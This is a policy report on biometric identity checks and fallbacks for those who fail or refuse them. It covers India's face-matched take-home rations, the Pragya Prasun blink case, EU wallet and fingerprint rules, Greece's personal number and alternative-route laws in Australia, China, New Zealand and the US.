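By June 2026 the ministry had verified 97.87% of the 43.7 million people on its active list for take-home rations, up from 70.82% in July 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*. That left 932,322 people unmatched. State rates ranged from 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh to 99.94% in Karnataka, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026).

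Two opposition members of parliament, Mansoor Ali Khan and Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, had asked how many people had received food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry gave the matching rate but no count of people denied food. Some of the 932,322 may have received their rations by another route. Officials could probably find out how many, because the app also records deliveries. The Press Information Bureau reported, for example, that more than 55 million people had received supplementary food on at least 15 days in May 2026.

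The 97.87% figure may also reflect how many people had registered more than how many received food. In December 2025, when most people had already completed their paperwork, the ministry said that only 27.9 million of 47.3 million beneficiaries had received rations through face recognition. Deccan Herald reported that the ministry gave this share as 52.68%, although 27.9 million is 59% of 47.3 million. Some centres had no food to hand out and others may have given it without a scan, so the figure does not establish Rizwan's claim that nearly half had been "locked out".

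A third difficulty is that the rate goes up when people who fail leave the list. Anganwadi workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted "100% FRS [facial recognition system] completion" on the dashboard and often told them to replace women who repeatedly failed with others who could pass. The list shrank by about 3.6 million between December and June. This does not prove that officials removed eligible people, because children outgrow the scheme and the ministry may have changed whom it counts. But the published rate does not show whether deleted entries were fake or belonged to eligible mothers.

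Karnataka's anganwadi centres failed to match only 1,504 people out of 2.3 million, or about one in 1,500. The best system in the NIST kiosk test missed about one genuine match in 30 under a strict cutoff. Matching should be harder for anganwadi workers, who use ordinary phones, often in poor light, and many Aadhaar photographs are years old. Repeated attempts, a looser cutoff or the removal of people who failed could explain much of the gap.

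The figures also do not distinguish people who refused to be scanned from people who could not pass. Nagaland, which is mainly Christian like Mizoram, had a rate of only 88.92%, but poor connections and long distances are at least as likely as religious refusal to explain the rates there and in Arunachal Pradesh. Kerala's rate was only 90.91% even though the state is much easier to travel around, so local administration probably matters too.

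### Women who dropped off the list

Rizwan interviewed more than 15 anganwadi workers in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, along with women who had lost their rations. One of these women, whom she calls Renu, was 26 and had given birth ten weeks before her food stopped. The software could not match her face with a photograph taken when she was 18. She also could not receive the password, because her husband had the phone linked to her Aadhaar number with him on a building site in Delhi. Her centre told her that her name was no longer on the list.

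Another woman, Preeti, was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and had gone without rations for four months. She twice travelled four kilometres to update her Aadhaar photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down. She had a healthy baby in December but was still off the list afterwards. Neither she nor the other excluded women had heard of the ministry's helpline.

Neelam, the worker at one centre in Bihar, said that three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places because their faces no longer matched. The cases from these centres show that the system turned away people who were willing to be scanned, which the national percentage does not reflect. They cannot establish a national rate, because the centres were few and the journalist was looking for problems.

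Neelam asked women to wipe off sweat or lipstick, and told one to take her dupatta, a long scarf, off her head. None of the women in Rizwan's report objected on religious grounds. But a woman who covers her head as a religious duty would face the same demand as the Sikhs in France, and she would face it in front of a queue, with her family's food at stake.

The failures also affect children. Supervisors told Shyamla Devi, a worker in Jharkhand, to drop at least four children after their mothers' records failed. She kept feeding them with whatever she had. The 2018 judgment said that officials may not deny a benefit to a child who has no Aadhaar number, so it is hard to see how they could deny one because the mother's face match failed.

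In February 2026, after protests by workers, the ministry updated the app to accept voter cards, passports, bank passbooks or ration cards from pregnant women and nursing mothers, with a supervisor's approval. This should help women whose Aadhaar details are out of date, and perhaps some who refuse the number. Rizwan reports that women who use these documents must still go through facial recognition.

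*Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) recommends making face matching optional and asks the government to suspend it wherever it keeps eligible people from food. It also calls for refusal rates to be published, which would let the ministry test its own case for face matching. The ministry has released no figures on the fraud it has prevented, so outsiders cannot compare the food saved with the food withheld.

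### The Jharkhand trial

There is better evidence on an earlier check, in which shops selling subsidised grain scanned customers' fingerprints. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised trial of its introduction in Jharkhand, covering 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The areas that got the requirement first were chosen at random, so the two groups were otherwise alike on average and later differences between them could be attributed to the fingerprint check.

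By itself, the check did not measurably reduce leakage, the grain that the government pays for but eligible households never receive. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less.

The state then began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage fell a great deal after this change, but so did the amount households received. Over the reforms as a whole, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

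Jean Drèze and his co-authors objected in Ideas for India, an economics site, that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown biometric checks to reduce leakage. They were right, because the randomised comparison found no such reduction, and the evidence for the later fall comes from comparing trends over time, which is a weaker method. Still, large changes that coincide with a reform deserve attention, and the same caution applies to the harm that Muralidharan and colleagues found in that later stage.

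Fingerprint and face matching fail for different reasons, so the Jharkhand numbers do not predict how many mothers the Poshan Tracker will reject. The trial is still relevant because the households that lost most in its randomised stage had a paperwork problem, a missing link between two records. Many of Rizwan's cases also failed at the password step, before any face matching. A more accurate face matcher would not fix either problem.

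The other feature is the link between scans and supplies. One supervisor warned anganwadi workers in a message that future ration quantities for children aged three to six would depend on how many children the app had authenticated. If that became general practice, Devi would have no spare food for the children she was told to remove. In Mizoram, some families who refused Aadhaar reportedly kept their rations because local officials were lenient, but officials can do this only if they have grain that the system has not already assigned to someone else.

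### A bank account that required a blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reported that staff insisted she blink for the camera, which she could not do because of her injuries. She and other survivors petitioned India's Supreme Court, which heard their case together with one from Amar Jain, who is blind.

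Indian banks must verify new customers under anti-money-laundering rules called "know your customer" (KYC). Digital KYC requires a live photograph. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banks, told the Supreme Court of India in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) that its rules did not require customers to blink to show they were live. The telecommunications department said the same about SIM cards. The securities regulator listed other signs of life that firms could use, such as nodding or a changing expression.

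No regulator had required the blink test that kept Prasun from opening an account. Banks had to confirm that a customer was live, many chose to do this by asking the customer to blink, and counter staff treated blinking as a legal requirement. The petitioners added that many firms refused to check documents offline even where the rules required it. Some online-only companies had no office near the customer.

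On 30 April 2025 the court held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and issued 20 directions. Several changed what a firm must do when its software cannot verify someone:

- The Reserve Bank must tell banks to accept other proof of liveness besides blinking.
- Firms must accept an image of a thumbprint during digital checks, since many blind customers cannot produce a consistent signature.
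- The paper-based process must stay open to the petitioners and people in similar positions.
- A designated human officer must be able to override an automated rejection when an accessibility problem caused it.
- Firms must have their systems audited for accessibility and involve blind people in testing new apps.

Before the order on paper checks, the telecommunications department had abolished them for SIM cards from 1 January 2024, to make verification more secure. Prasun complained in February, and in March the department allowed paper again for exceptional cases, including disabled customers. Paper checks require neither a live photograph nor a blink. The department restored this option in about five weeks, which suggests that keeping it would have been easy.

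In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India began to implement the Supreme Court's order at the banks. It amended its rules to require that a liveness check not exclude a "person with special needs" and that an officer record the reasons for a rejection. The amendment also added Aadhaar face authentication to the accepted methods of verification. On 14 August, in the circular *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), it told all banks and other regulated firms to take "appropriate measures" to comply. The circular set no deadline and did not describe a suitable measure, so a customer like Prasun still depends on how her branch interprets it.

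The Madhya Pradesh High Court has applied similar reasoning to employment. Vinod Kumar Meena was chosen for a job at the Life Insurance Corporation of India, a state-owned insurer, but lost it when his biometric verification failed during recruitment. According to Biometric Update's *Indian high court rules that biometric verification failure cannot deny legal rights*, Justice Subodh Abhyankar accepted that such checks help keep selection fair, but held that a machine alone should not decide who someone is. He ordered the company to verify Meena's identity from documents, such as a passport or driving licence, and to issue his appointment letter within four weeks.

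### Would the fallback admit someone who refuses?

All these arrangements were first made for people who wanted to pass the check or did not object to it. Some would also help conscientious refusers, depending on what they refuse.

| Fallback | Intended users | Use to a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Offline face matching for rations | Women at centres without a signal | None, because the app still scans the face |
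| Nominee for rations | Registered women and girls who cannot reach the centre | Some, for a woman who accepts registration but not repeated scans |
| Other identity documents for rations | Pregnant women and nursing mothers, with a supervisor's approval | Some, for a woman who refuses Aadhaar but not the camera |
| Paper check for SIM cards | Disabled customers and other exceptional cases | Full for many refusers, if the department counted them as exceptional |
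| Human override at banks | People whom an accessibility problem kept from verification | None as the order is worded |

The nominee option comes closest to letting one person face the camera for another, but it would trouble some believers. John Abraham in Mumbai thought Aadhaar was the mark of the beast, and someone who shared his view might not want a neighbour to take part in it on her behalf.

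Officials can defend treating people who cannot use face matching differently from those who refuse it. Acid scars are visible and a doctor can certify blindness, but nobody can check whether an objection is sincere. Prasun could not have avoided her problem by changing her mind, as an objector could. A paper alternative open to anyone who objects would also attract people with something to hide, and identity theft is a problem for banks and phone companies.

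That argument is more convincing for a bank account opened from home than for a packet of food. The app averages about 64 registered beneficiaries per centre, and most workers stay in the same village until they retire, so a worker knows who is pregnant. But the face match exists partly to check on the worker, so her word alone cannot replace it. Approval from a second person could replace it. The February update already relies on a supervisor to approve identity documents, and she could also confirm that a woman who refuses the camera exists and is entitled to food. This would take some of the supervisor's time, and a corrupt supervisor could abuse it, but she could abuse the existing document route too.

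Meena's case could help or hurt objectors. Abhyankar took the view that documents can establish identity when a machine does not, which would help anyone with a passport. But he was concerned with failures "beyond the control of the parties", and an employer would argue that a refusal is within the applicant's control. An objector who admits her reasons could therefore do worse than one who turns her head slightly until the scan fails. A rule that rewards faking a failed scan protects conscience poorly and gives officials worse information about why people are missing from the system.

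An objector could make a better argument from equality. The American coal company Consol lost partly because it let two injured miners use a keypad but refused Beverly Butcher the same option. India has no close equivalent of the statute he used, but its constitution guarantees equal treatment and freedom of conscience. An office that already runs a paper process for some customers cannot claim that paper is impossible, so it has to explain why extending the process to one more customer would do harm.

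Indian telecoms law already allows some refusals. After the 2018 judgment struck down compulsory Aadhaar for phones, parliament amended the Telegraph Act in 2019. As the department told the court in Prasun's case, customers may now choose which identification to use, and no company may deny them service for lacking an Aadhaar number. Abraham could therefore buy a SIM card without Aadhaar and without explaining his objection from Revelation. But if he also refused the live photograph, he would need the paper process, which was open to any customer until the end of 2023 and now requires an exceptional reason.

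## The European Union's optional wallet and its compulsory identifiers

The European Union has promised more to people who refuse its new digital identity wallet than India's courts have promised to people who refuse Aadhaar. Every member state must offer the wallet, a free phone app, but its use is voluntary, and EU law forbids leaving people worse off for not using it. But the Union also requires fingerprints in national identity cards, and Greece is assigning its citizens a single identification number whether or not they ask for one.

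### How the wallet works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) created the wallet by amending the eIDAS Regulation, the Union's 2014 law on electronic identification. The app stores a person's basic identity data along with digital documents such as a driving licence or a university degree. A check involves several steps:

1. Set-up. The user proves who she is to a high standard, for example with an electronic identity she already has.
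2. Registration. A bank or other organisation that wants to check wallets registers with its government and declares which data it will request. It may not ask users for anything else.
3. Request. The bank identifies itself to the user and asks for particular details, such as her name and date of birth.
4. Approval. She decides whether to share them.
5. Record. The app logs what the bank requested and what she shared.

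The regulation does not require a face scan or fingerprint to unlock the wallet. It defines strong authentication as two independent proofs from different categories: something the user knows, something they have and something they are. A PIN and a phone would meet that definition.

Parts of the wallet's design also address fears of surveillance. Companies and public bodies that issue digital documents must not track where people use them, and users can go by a pseudonym wherever the law does not require their real identity. These rules might have reassured Nataliia Yazhyk, who objected to Ukraine's combined register, but they would not reassure someone who objects to any permanent identifier, because the wallet must contain data that uniquely represent its holder.

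### Who must respect a refusal

Article 5a(15) of the amended regulation makes the wallet voluntary. For people who do not use it, access to public and private services, to jobs and to business "shall not in any way be restricted or made disadvantageous". They must still be able to use services "by other existing identification and authentication means".

The alternative is open to everyone, so religious and secular refusers have the same right. Because the article covers jobs, a member state could not make the wallet the only proof of a right to work, which British ministers planned to do with their own digital ID.

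The article does not specify who must comply. Under the regulation's preamble, member states should not limit access for non-users "directly or indirectly" and should provide suitable alternatives. It is less certain that private firms must comply, but EU regulations apply directly, and the wording covers private services. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, assumes in *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (V)* that service providers may not turn someone away just for not presenting a wallet.

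The regulation is much clearer about who must accept the wallet from people who want to use it. Public bodies must accept it wherever an online service requires electronic identification. Private firms must accept it if law or contract requires them to use strong authentication, in fields such as banking, energy, transport, health and telecommunications, although firms with fewer than 50 staff are generally exempt. Very large online platforms must accept it for logging in. The exemption for small firms covers only the duty to accept the wallet, and Article 5a(15) contains no similar exception.

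Enforcement is weak. The official summary on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, describes "robust protections against discrimination", but each country's wallet supervisors mainly oversee the organisations that provide wallets. They can cancel a bank's registration if it uses the wallet system illegally or fraudulently, but this power does not obviously cover a bank that gives poor service to people who do not use the system. Member states must set effective penalties for breaches, but the regulation specifies the size of fines only for trust service providers, such as companies that issue electronic signatures. Wallet users can report a suspicious request for data in the app. Someone who refuses the wallet cannot, and would probably have to go to court or find a regulator willing to take up the complaint under another law.

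### The deadline of 24 December 2026

Only three countries had delivered a wallet by mid-September 2026, and Euronews expected the other 24 to miss the 24 December deadline (*EU digital wallet*, 2026). Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported that Romania had launched its app, ROWallet, shortly before mid-September.

At the start of December, Gatis Ozols, a senior official in Latvia's digital ministry, said that practically no country would launch its wallet on time. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, and Latvia on its own rules and procurement. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that he called the Latvian wallet an optional extra way to use documents.

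The delay means there is almost no evidence yet of how banks, employers and public offices will treat people who refuse. It also gives governments time to decide who will handle complaints before many services depend on the app.

### Three minutes or three days

The AEPD warns that an optional wallet could become hard to avoid. In its hypothetical example, a company verifies wallet users in three minutes but takes three days to verify everyone else. The company would refuse nobody, but the delay would amount to de facto compulsion, because people without the wallet could miss an urgent payment or a job that goes to the first suitable applicant.

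Read literally, Article 5a(15) forbids the three-day wait, because a slower service is a disadvantage. The company can reasonably reply that a signed digital record takes less time to check than a paper document, and that the wallet could not offer its main benefit if every difference in speed were unlawful. Courts will probably have to tolerate some delay, so they will need a way to tell how much delay the paper check requires.

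Suppose a bank takes on 10,000 customers a month, 2% of them refuse the wallet, and a clerk needs 20 minutes to check each refuser's papers. The checks would take about 67 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a three-day wait would usually result from the bank's staffing decisions rather than the check itself. A court could ask the bank for its real figures.

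Cost is a stronger argument for the bank. If a staffed desk costs €20,000 a month and handles 2,000 visits, each visit costs €10. If most customers move to the wallet and visits fall to 200, each one costs €100. The bank then has a good commercial reason to close the desk or charge for it, even if nobody there wants to pressure objectors. A fee would be a disadvantage on any ordinary reading of the article. Closing the desk is harder to challenge, because the article protects "other existing" means of identification without requiring any of them to involve paper or a person. If the bank's only other existing method is a selfie in its own app, it could claim to have complied.

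The AEPD also describes less visible pressure. An account form could share a customer's address and employment details unless she finds the right setting several screens in. Customers who decline could face extra paperwork or lose the fast service. People without the wallet might also pay more for financial products.

Banks must accept the wallet for strong authentication from December 2027. The AEPD warns that a bank that also requires biometrics, and offers no other way to verify new customers, will exclude people whose phones are too old or whose faces the software handles badly. Such a bank would also exclude conscientious refusers, and it could not blame the wallet regulation, which allows authentication without biometrics. Draft standards under the Union's new anti-money-laundering law cover documents, electronic credentials and other ways of signing up customers digitally, according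 to Liang (2026), in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*. That gives banks several methods, though many digital sign-ups include a face scan.

Most of the AEPD's examples concern people who cannot use the wallet, but the agency says the rules do too little for anyone "unable or unwilling" to do so. It wants the law to require alternative authentication methods, support for older phones and help for people with few digital skills. It also asks for explicit protection for non-users against discrimination, which suggests it doubts Article 5a(15) will be enough.

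### What data protection law and the AI Act add

A customer whose bank accepts only a face scan may get more help from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law. The GDPR bans the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. For a private firm the obvious exception is explicit consent, which is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. A bank that makes the scan a condition of opening an account therefore cannot rely on consent. It must offer another way to prove identity or rely on a law that authorises the scan for reasons of substantial public interest.

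Like the British order against Serco Leisure, the consent rule helps people whatever their reasons for refusing. Small firms have to follow it too, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would still have to decide whether the three-day wait means that consent is not freely given.

Governments usually pass a law instead of relying on consent, because under the GDPR's preamble it is doubtful that people can freely refuse a public authority that has power over them. Ireland's welfare department failed to identify a valid legal basis for its face templates, but a government whose law is clear and proportionate can make biometrics compulsory without breaching the GDPR.

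The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In many such cases the person can ask for human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that leads a bank to reject a new customer. The ruling is less useful to someone who declines the scan, because the software never produces a score for her to dispute.

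In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new exception to the GDPR's ban on processing biometric data to identify people. It would let firms verify a person biometrically without her consent if the biometric data, or the means of checking them, stayed under her sole control, for example on her own phone. This would satisfy many people who fear leaks. But a believer who thinks the scan itself is wrong could no longer argue that the firm needs her consent, which may be her best argument.

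The AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, adds little for refusers. Its list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for a face, but leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as most banks' face checks do. The list's credit-scoring category also excludes tools for detecting financial fraud. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, which may cover some systems that score welfare claimants for fraud risk. Those systems need human oversight, and people can demand an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. But the Act does not entitle anyone to prove their identity in another way.

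The Act's bans, including one on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, took effect on 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects a customer whose bank compares her selfie with her passport photograph, because that check is not a listed use.

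### The portrait in the wallet

The 2024 regulation does not mention a photograph, but the Commission later tried to require one through its technical rules. Ten member states, including Germany, Spain and Italy, opposed a compulsory portrait, according to epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group that campaigned against it. The Commission withdrew its proposal before a vote planned for 6 May 2026. On 18 June the member states agreed that every wallet would include a portrait but that each country could let its users opt out.

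The Commission wanted the portrait because it helps staff confirm in person that the phone belongs to the person holding it, and because an international standard for mobile driving licences, which Australia, Canada and Japan have adopted, requires one. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet biometric compromise draws privacy concerns* reports the Commission's assurance that users would have to approve each disclosure and that nobody could demand the portrait for a simple age check.

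epicenter.works had warned that a signed facial image could go to a company every time someone proved their age or ordered a book. The Commission's assurance largely answers that point, provided the software works as described. It does not answer the group's other worry, that employers, police and border guards will ask and people will feel unable to say no. Thomas Lohninger, the group's director, said there are many situations "where consent is not really given".

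The final rules, adopted on 15 July, address this with a warning. Before a portrait leaves the wallet, the app must alert the user and get her explicit confirmation, according to *eIDAS*, a summary published by the wallet company iGrant.io. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) adds that the warning must state that she is about to share biometric data. This will stop people from sharing a portrait by accident, but a job applicant who needs the job will still knowingly share hers.

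The biometrics opt-out therefore matters more than the warning, but its availability depends on where a person lives. *Germany approves digital ID law with biometrics opt-out for EUDI Wallet* (Burt, 2026) reports that the wallet law Germany approved in October 2026 includes an opt-out, but other governments do not have to offer one.

Even in Germany, the opt-out would do little for someone with the Hutterites' beliefs. She could leave her picture out of the wallet, but she would normally need an identity card to set it up, and the card has her picture on it. The opt-out is most useful to people who accept a photograph on a card but do not want to send companies a digital copy.

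### Fingerprints in identity cards

New identity cards in the Union have had to store two fingerprints on their chip since August 2021. A German citizen asked the city of Wiesbaden for a card without fingerprints, and the city refused. His case, which the campaign group Digitalcourage supported, reached the Court of Justice as C-61/22.

In March 2024 the court declared the fingerprint regulation invalid, but only because the Union had passed it under the wrong procedure. The correct procedure requires a unanimous vote in the Council, where member states' governments vote on EU laws. The judges kept the regulation in force until the end of 2026 at the latest, to give the Union time to replace it.

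The judges rejected the privacy argument, accepting that taking fingerprints interferes with private life but finding it a proportionate way to prevent forgery and to let officials in one country check cards from another. They reasoned that a photograph alone would be less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face. Like the majority in India's Aadhaar case, they asked whether a less intrusive method would work as well.

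In *The clock is ticking for mandatory fingerprints in ID cards*, Digitalcourage complains that local offices may keep the prints for up to 90 days, during which hackers could steal them, and that national law can allow other uses. The risk of theft is real but limited, since the prints otherwise stay on the holder's card and the regulation does not set up a central database. The court left the question of other uses to national parliaments.

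The group hoped that a single government would block the replacement, since two had voted against the original in 2019, but none did. In June 2025 the Council adopted Regulation 2025/1208, which keeps the two-fingerprint requirement in place beyond the court's deadline.

The fingerprint rules exempt young children and people who physically cannot give prints. They do not exempt people who refuse on grounds of conscience, even though offices must already be able to issue cards without prints. A similar distinction helped Beverly Butcher win his case against the coal company Consol. Adults in Germany must own an identity card or a passport, and an objector cannot avoid fingerprinting by choosing an ordinary passport, because it contains fingerprints too. The Court of Justice upheld the passport requirement in 2013.

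### Greece's personal number and new cards

In 2025 the Greek government introduced a personal number that will gradually replace people's separate identity card, tax and social security numbers and connect the state's registers. The new identity cards, which carry the chip that EU law requires, had already upset many Orthodox believers.

The governing synod of the Church of Greece discussed the personal number in June 2025 after a briefing from its lawyers. According to Protothema's *The Holy Synod on the Personal Number* (2025), the synod found no theological objection to the number and no case that it violated constitutional freedoms. The synod reasoned that the number would not be people's only identification, since public offices would still ask for their names and birth details, and that it would replace numbers they already had.

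The first reason addresses believers' fear that a number will replace their Christian name. The second is less convincing, because merging three separate numbers into one makes it easier to combine a person's tax, health and police records. That merger is the whole problem for someone like Hmingropuia in Mizoram, who feared a single card for everything.

The statement also gave refusers less support than the Russian bishops had, since it did not ask the state to make the number voluntary.

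In November 2025 a group of Greek abbots publicly disagreed, saying in a statement published as OrthoChristian's *Announcement of Holy Monasteries and Holy Hesychasteria* (2025) that the state had not properly explained what the new cards contain or can do, and that the media ridiculed anyone who objected. They accepted that officials present the card as a way to simplify daily life, but thought it sacrificed too much in fundamental rights. They expected it to become a card for electronic services and gradually trap people in a digital system. The spread of Ireland's Public Services Card shows that this worry is plausible.

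A Greek who refuses the new card would probably have a stronger case in court than one who refuses the number, because she would have to pose for a photograph and give her fingerprints to get the card. Protothema reported that people who did not apply for a number in time would get one automatically from 5 September, and automatic assignment weakens a legal claim, as it did for the three Russian women in *Skugar*. Protothema also reported that people could choose two of the digits, but this does not help someone who objects to any number.

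The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, has given holders of old identity cards some help. A man needed to travel for his wife's medical care, but police refused to renew his passport because his identity card dated from May 1972 and should, they said, have been replaced after 15 years. To Vima reported that the court ordered police to proceed with the renewal while his case continued. The court noted that police had accepted the same card for a passport in 2015, and it had already ruled in 2021 that old cards stay valid until the state formally replaces them.

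The order let the man use his old card for another purpose, but it did not concern religion or the new cards. An objector with an old card could make the same argument while the card remained valid. That may not be long, because the Union's 2019 rules set August 2026 as the latest expiry date for cards without machine-readable text. A young Greek applying for a first card never had this option.

### The Swiss vote

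Switzerland, which is outside the Union, approved its own electronic identity in a September 2025 referendum with 50.39% of the vote. The Federal Democratic Union, a small conservative Christian party, asked the country's highest court to overturn the result because of donations to the Yes campaign, which reportedly included 30,000 francs from the telecoms company Swisscom. Biometric Update's *Switzerland Supreme Court says digital ID plan should go ahead* reports that three of the five judges rejected the challenge, saying that it came too late and that the irregularities were not serious enough to have changed the outcome.

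The case was about campaign rules, so the judges did not consider whether a believer may refuse the e-ID. The narrow result still had some effect, as criticism continued after the vote and the government postponed the launch to December 2026 while it worked on technical and legal problems. The government also plans an identity card with a chip for biometric data, and says citizens will be able to choose their model. If one of the models has no chip, Swiss objectors will have an option that Germans and Greeks do not have under the Union's fingerprint rules.

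## Laws and standards that require a non-biometric route

The EU's wallet regulation forbids leaving people worse off for refusing the wallet, and Russia's law 572-FZ bars firms from making a service conditional on biometrics. Neither specifies in detail what the alternative must be like. Australia, China, New Zealand and the United States have more detailed rules or guidelines, none of which require people to explain why they refuse. These rules and guidelines differ on whether an organisation must provide an alternative and on how slow or awkward it can be.

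### Where an alternative is compulsory

Australia's Digital ID Act 2024 governs a national system for proving identity online through an approved provider, such as the app myID. Section 74 of the Act is headed "Creating and using a digital ID is voluntary" (Australian Government, 2024). According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Australia to implement landmark national Digital ID system*, a business must not require a digital ID as a condition of providing a service. This rule applies to organisations approved to accept digital IDs through the government's system.

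The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) regulates the system. Its *Voluntariness Obligation in the Australian Government Digital ID System* (2025) explains that these organisations must offer an alternative that is "not substantially less favourable". Someone who does not want to file a tax return through myID could log in with a username and password, use a registered tax agent or send in a paper form. An office may not limit people without a digital ID to viewing their records.

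The paper form would suit people who refuse cameras, apps or smartphones. But the Act concerns digital IDs, not biometrics, so an organisation could apparently comply by offering a different login that also requires a selfie. The guidance recommends, but does not require, telling people clearly about the alternative. It describes placing the alternative several screens deep as "not recommended", although many people would never find it there.

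The duty has two main exceptions. An organisation can require a digital ID for an online portal if people can get the same service another way that is reasonably accessible and not on substantially worse terms. It can also require one when somebody acts professionally for another business or organisation. An accountant filing a company's tax return may therefore need a digital ID, while a doctor with a personal legal duty to report a disease does not. An accountant who conscientiously objects to having one could lose clients, even though she could file her own return on paper.

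The ACCC can also exempt an organisation entirely. It considers whether the applicant is a small business, works only online, and has explored other ways to verify people. Federal bodies cannot get an exemption, and the ACCC thinks a state agency offering housing support is unlikely to get one. However, it gives emergency payments after a bushfire or flood as an example of the exceptional circumstances it might consider, because a digital ID could get money quickly to people who have lost their papers. This is a weak reason to require digital IDs rather than just offer them, since a slower alternative would delay only the people who chose it.

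Two senators worried about these exemptions before the Act passed. *Senators Canavan and Rennick's Additional Comments* reports that representatives of National Australia Bank and the Australian Banking Association could not assure a February 2024 hearing that they would not seek an exemption. This matters because the government planned to open the system to private organisations within two years, with banks among the first, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia’s Digital ID scheme* (2024). The ACCC's October 2025 guidance does not mention any enforcement action.

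China's rule covers far more organisations. The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025 and apply to anyone who uses face recognition in mainland China, except for research or to train algorithms. The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) reports that compulsory scans at hotel check-ins and entrances to residential areas had caused widespread concern.

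Under Article 10, an organisation may not use face recognition as its only way of verifying identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It must also give anyone who does not consent a "reasonable, convenient, and fast" alternative. Article 12 forbids misleading or coercing people into a face scan on the grounds of handling business or improving service. The Chinese wording is stricter about delay than the Australian wording because the alternative itself must be fast.

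But other national rules on using face recognition to verify identity also take precedence over Article 10. A hotel guest can therefore refuse a scan that the hotel itself requires, but not one required under national rules. The measures cover only faces, so an employer could comply by offering a hand scanner like the one Beverly Butcher refused in West Virginia. The measures also encourage organisations to verify people through the national population database and a national online identity service, to reduce the number of private face databases. This helps people who fear a leak from a hotel, but it doesn't help those who distrust the state.

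Anyone can complain to the authorities, which must deal with the complaint promptly and report the outcome. The measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws. The police are among the enforcers, so a person who objects to a scan the police want has little reason to expect help.

### Where an alternative is mostly advice

New Zealand's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025). The code has applied to new biometric systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026, so there has been little time to enforce it. It binds businesses, charities and public bodies, but not health agencies that process health information. Intelligence agencies are exempt from several of its rules.

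An organisation may use biometrics only if its purpose "cannot reasonably be achieved as effectively by an alternative means" with less risk to privacy. If access cards would work as well as a face scanner, the organisation may not scan anybody, so the test can protect everyone, much as the British order against Serco Leisure did. The organisation can put off meeting the test during a trial of up to six months, which can be extended once for up to six more.

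If the scanner passes the test, people who refuse it have less protection. The organisation must adopt reasonable privacy safeguards, but the Code does not explicitly require these to include an alternative. The organisation must also tell people clearly, before or when it collects their biometrics, whether an alternative exists, and it can meet that duty by telling them there isn't one.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's guide, *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2025), describes a non-biometric alternative as an important safeguard, though not always an appropriate one, for example when it would undermine fraud prevention. It also advises organisations not to hide the alternative, delay people who choose it, ask them for unnecessary information or penalise them. In one example, a gym lets members use a swipe card at a separate gate. If the gym instead barred members who refused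 the scan but kept charging them, they would have no genuine choice.

Under the guide, an organisation may also reasonably offer an alternative that is less effective than biometrics. Unlike the Aadhaar and EU fingerprint rulings, the guide allows that a method can be too weak to replace the scanner for everyone but good enough for the few people who refuse it. Cost alone does not excuse an organisation from offering an alternative unless the cost is wholly out of proportion.

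However, the Code is binding, and the regulator uses the guide as a benchmark when it investigates complaints. Consumer NZ complained that the draft Code lacked a safeguard for authorisation and opting out, according to Biometric Update's *Consumer and legal groups say New Zealand’s biometrics code still has deficiencies*. The final rule on safeguards does not mention opting out either.

The Code also requires organisations to consider the cultural effects of biometrics on Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people. This could lead an organisation to consider some objections based on belief in its decision, but it makes the assessment itself and need not exempt anyone. A person with a complaint must first try to resolve it with the organisation and can then go to the Privacy Commissioner.

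The American text, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is a technical standard that explains how organisations should confirm that new online users are who they claim to be. Since 2019 the White House budget office has required federal agencies to follow NIST's identity guidelines, including later versions, but the guidelines do not by themselves bind private firms.

NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. At the middle of its three levels of assurance, providers "should" offer more than one way to verify a person. One option is NIST's non-biometric pathway, in which a trained employee compares the applicant's face with an identity document or the provider posts a code to the applicant's confirmed address. Providers "shall" get explicit consent before they use biometrics, but a provider that offers only a biometric pathway can still conform, so an applicant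 who withholds consent may be unable to verify their identity with that provider.

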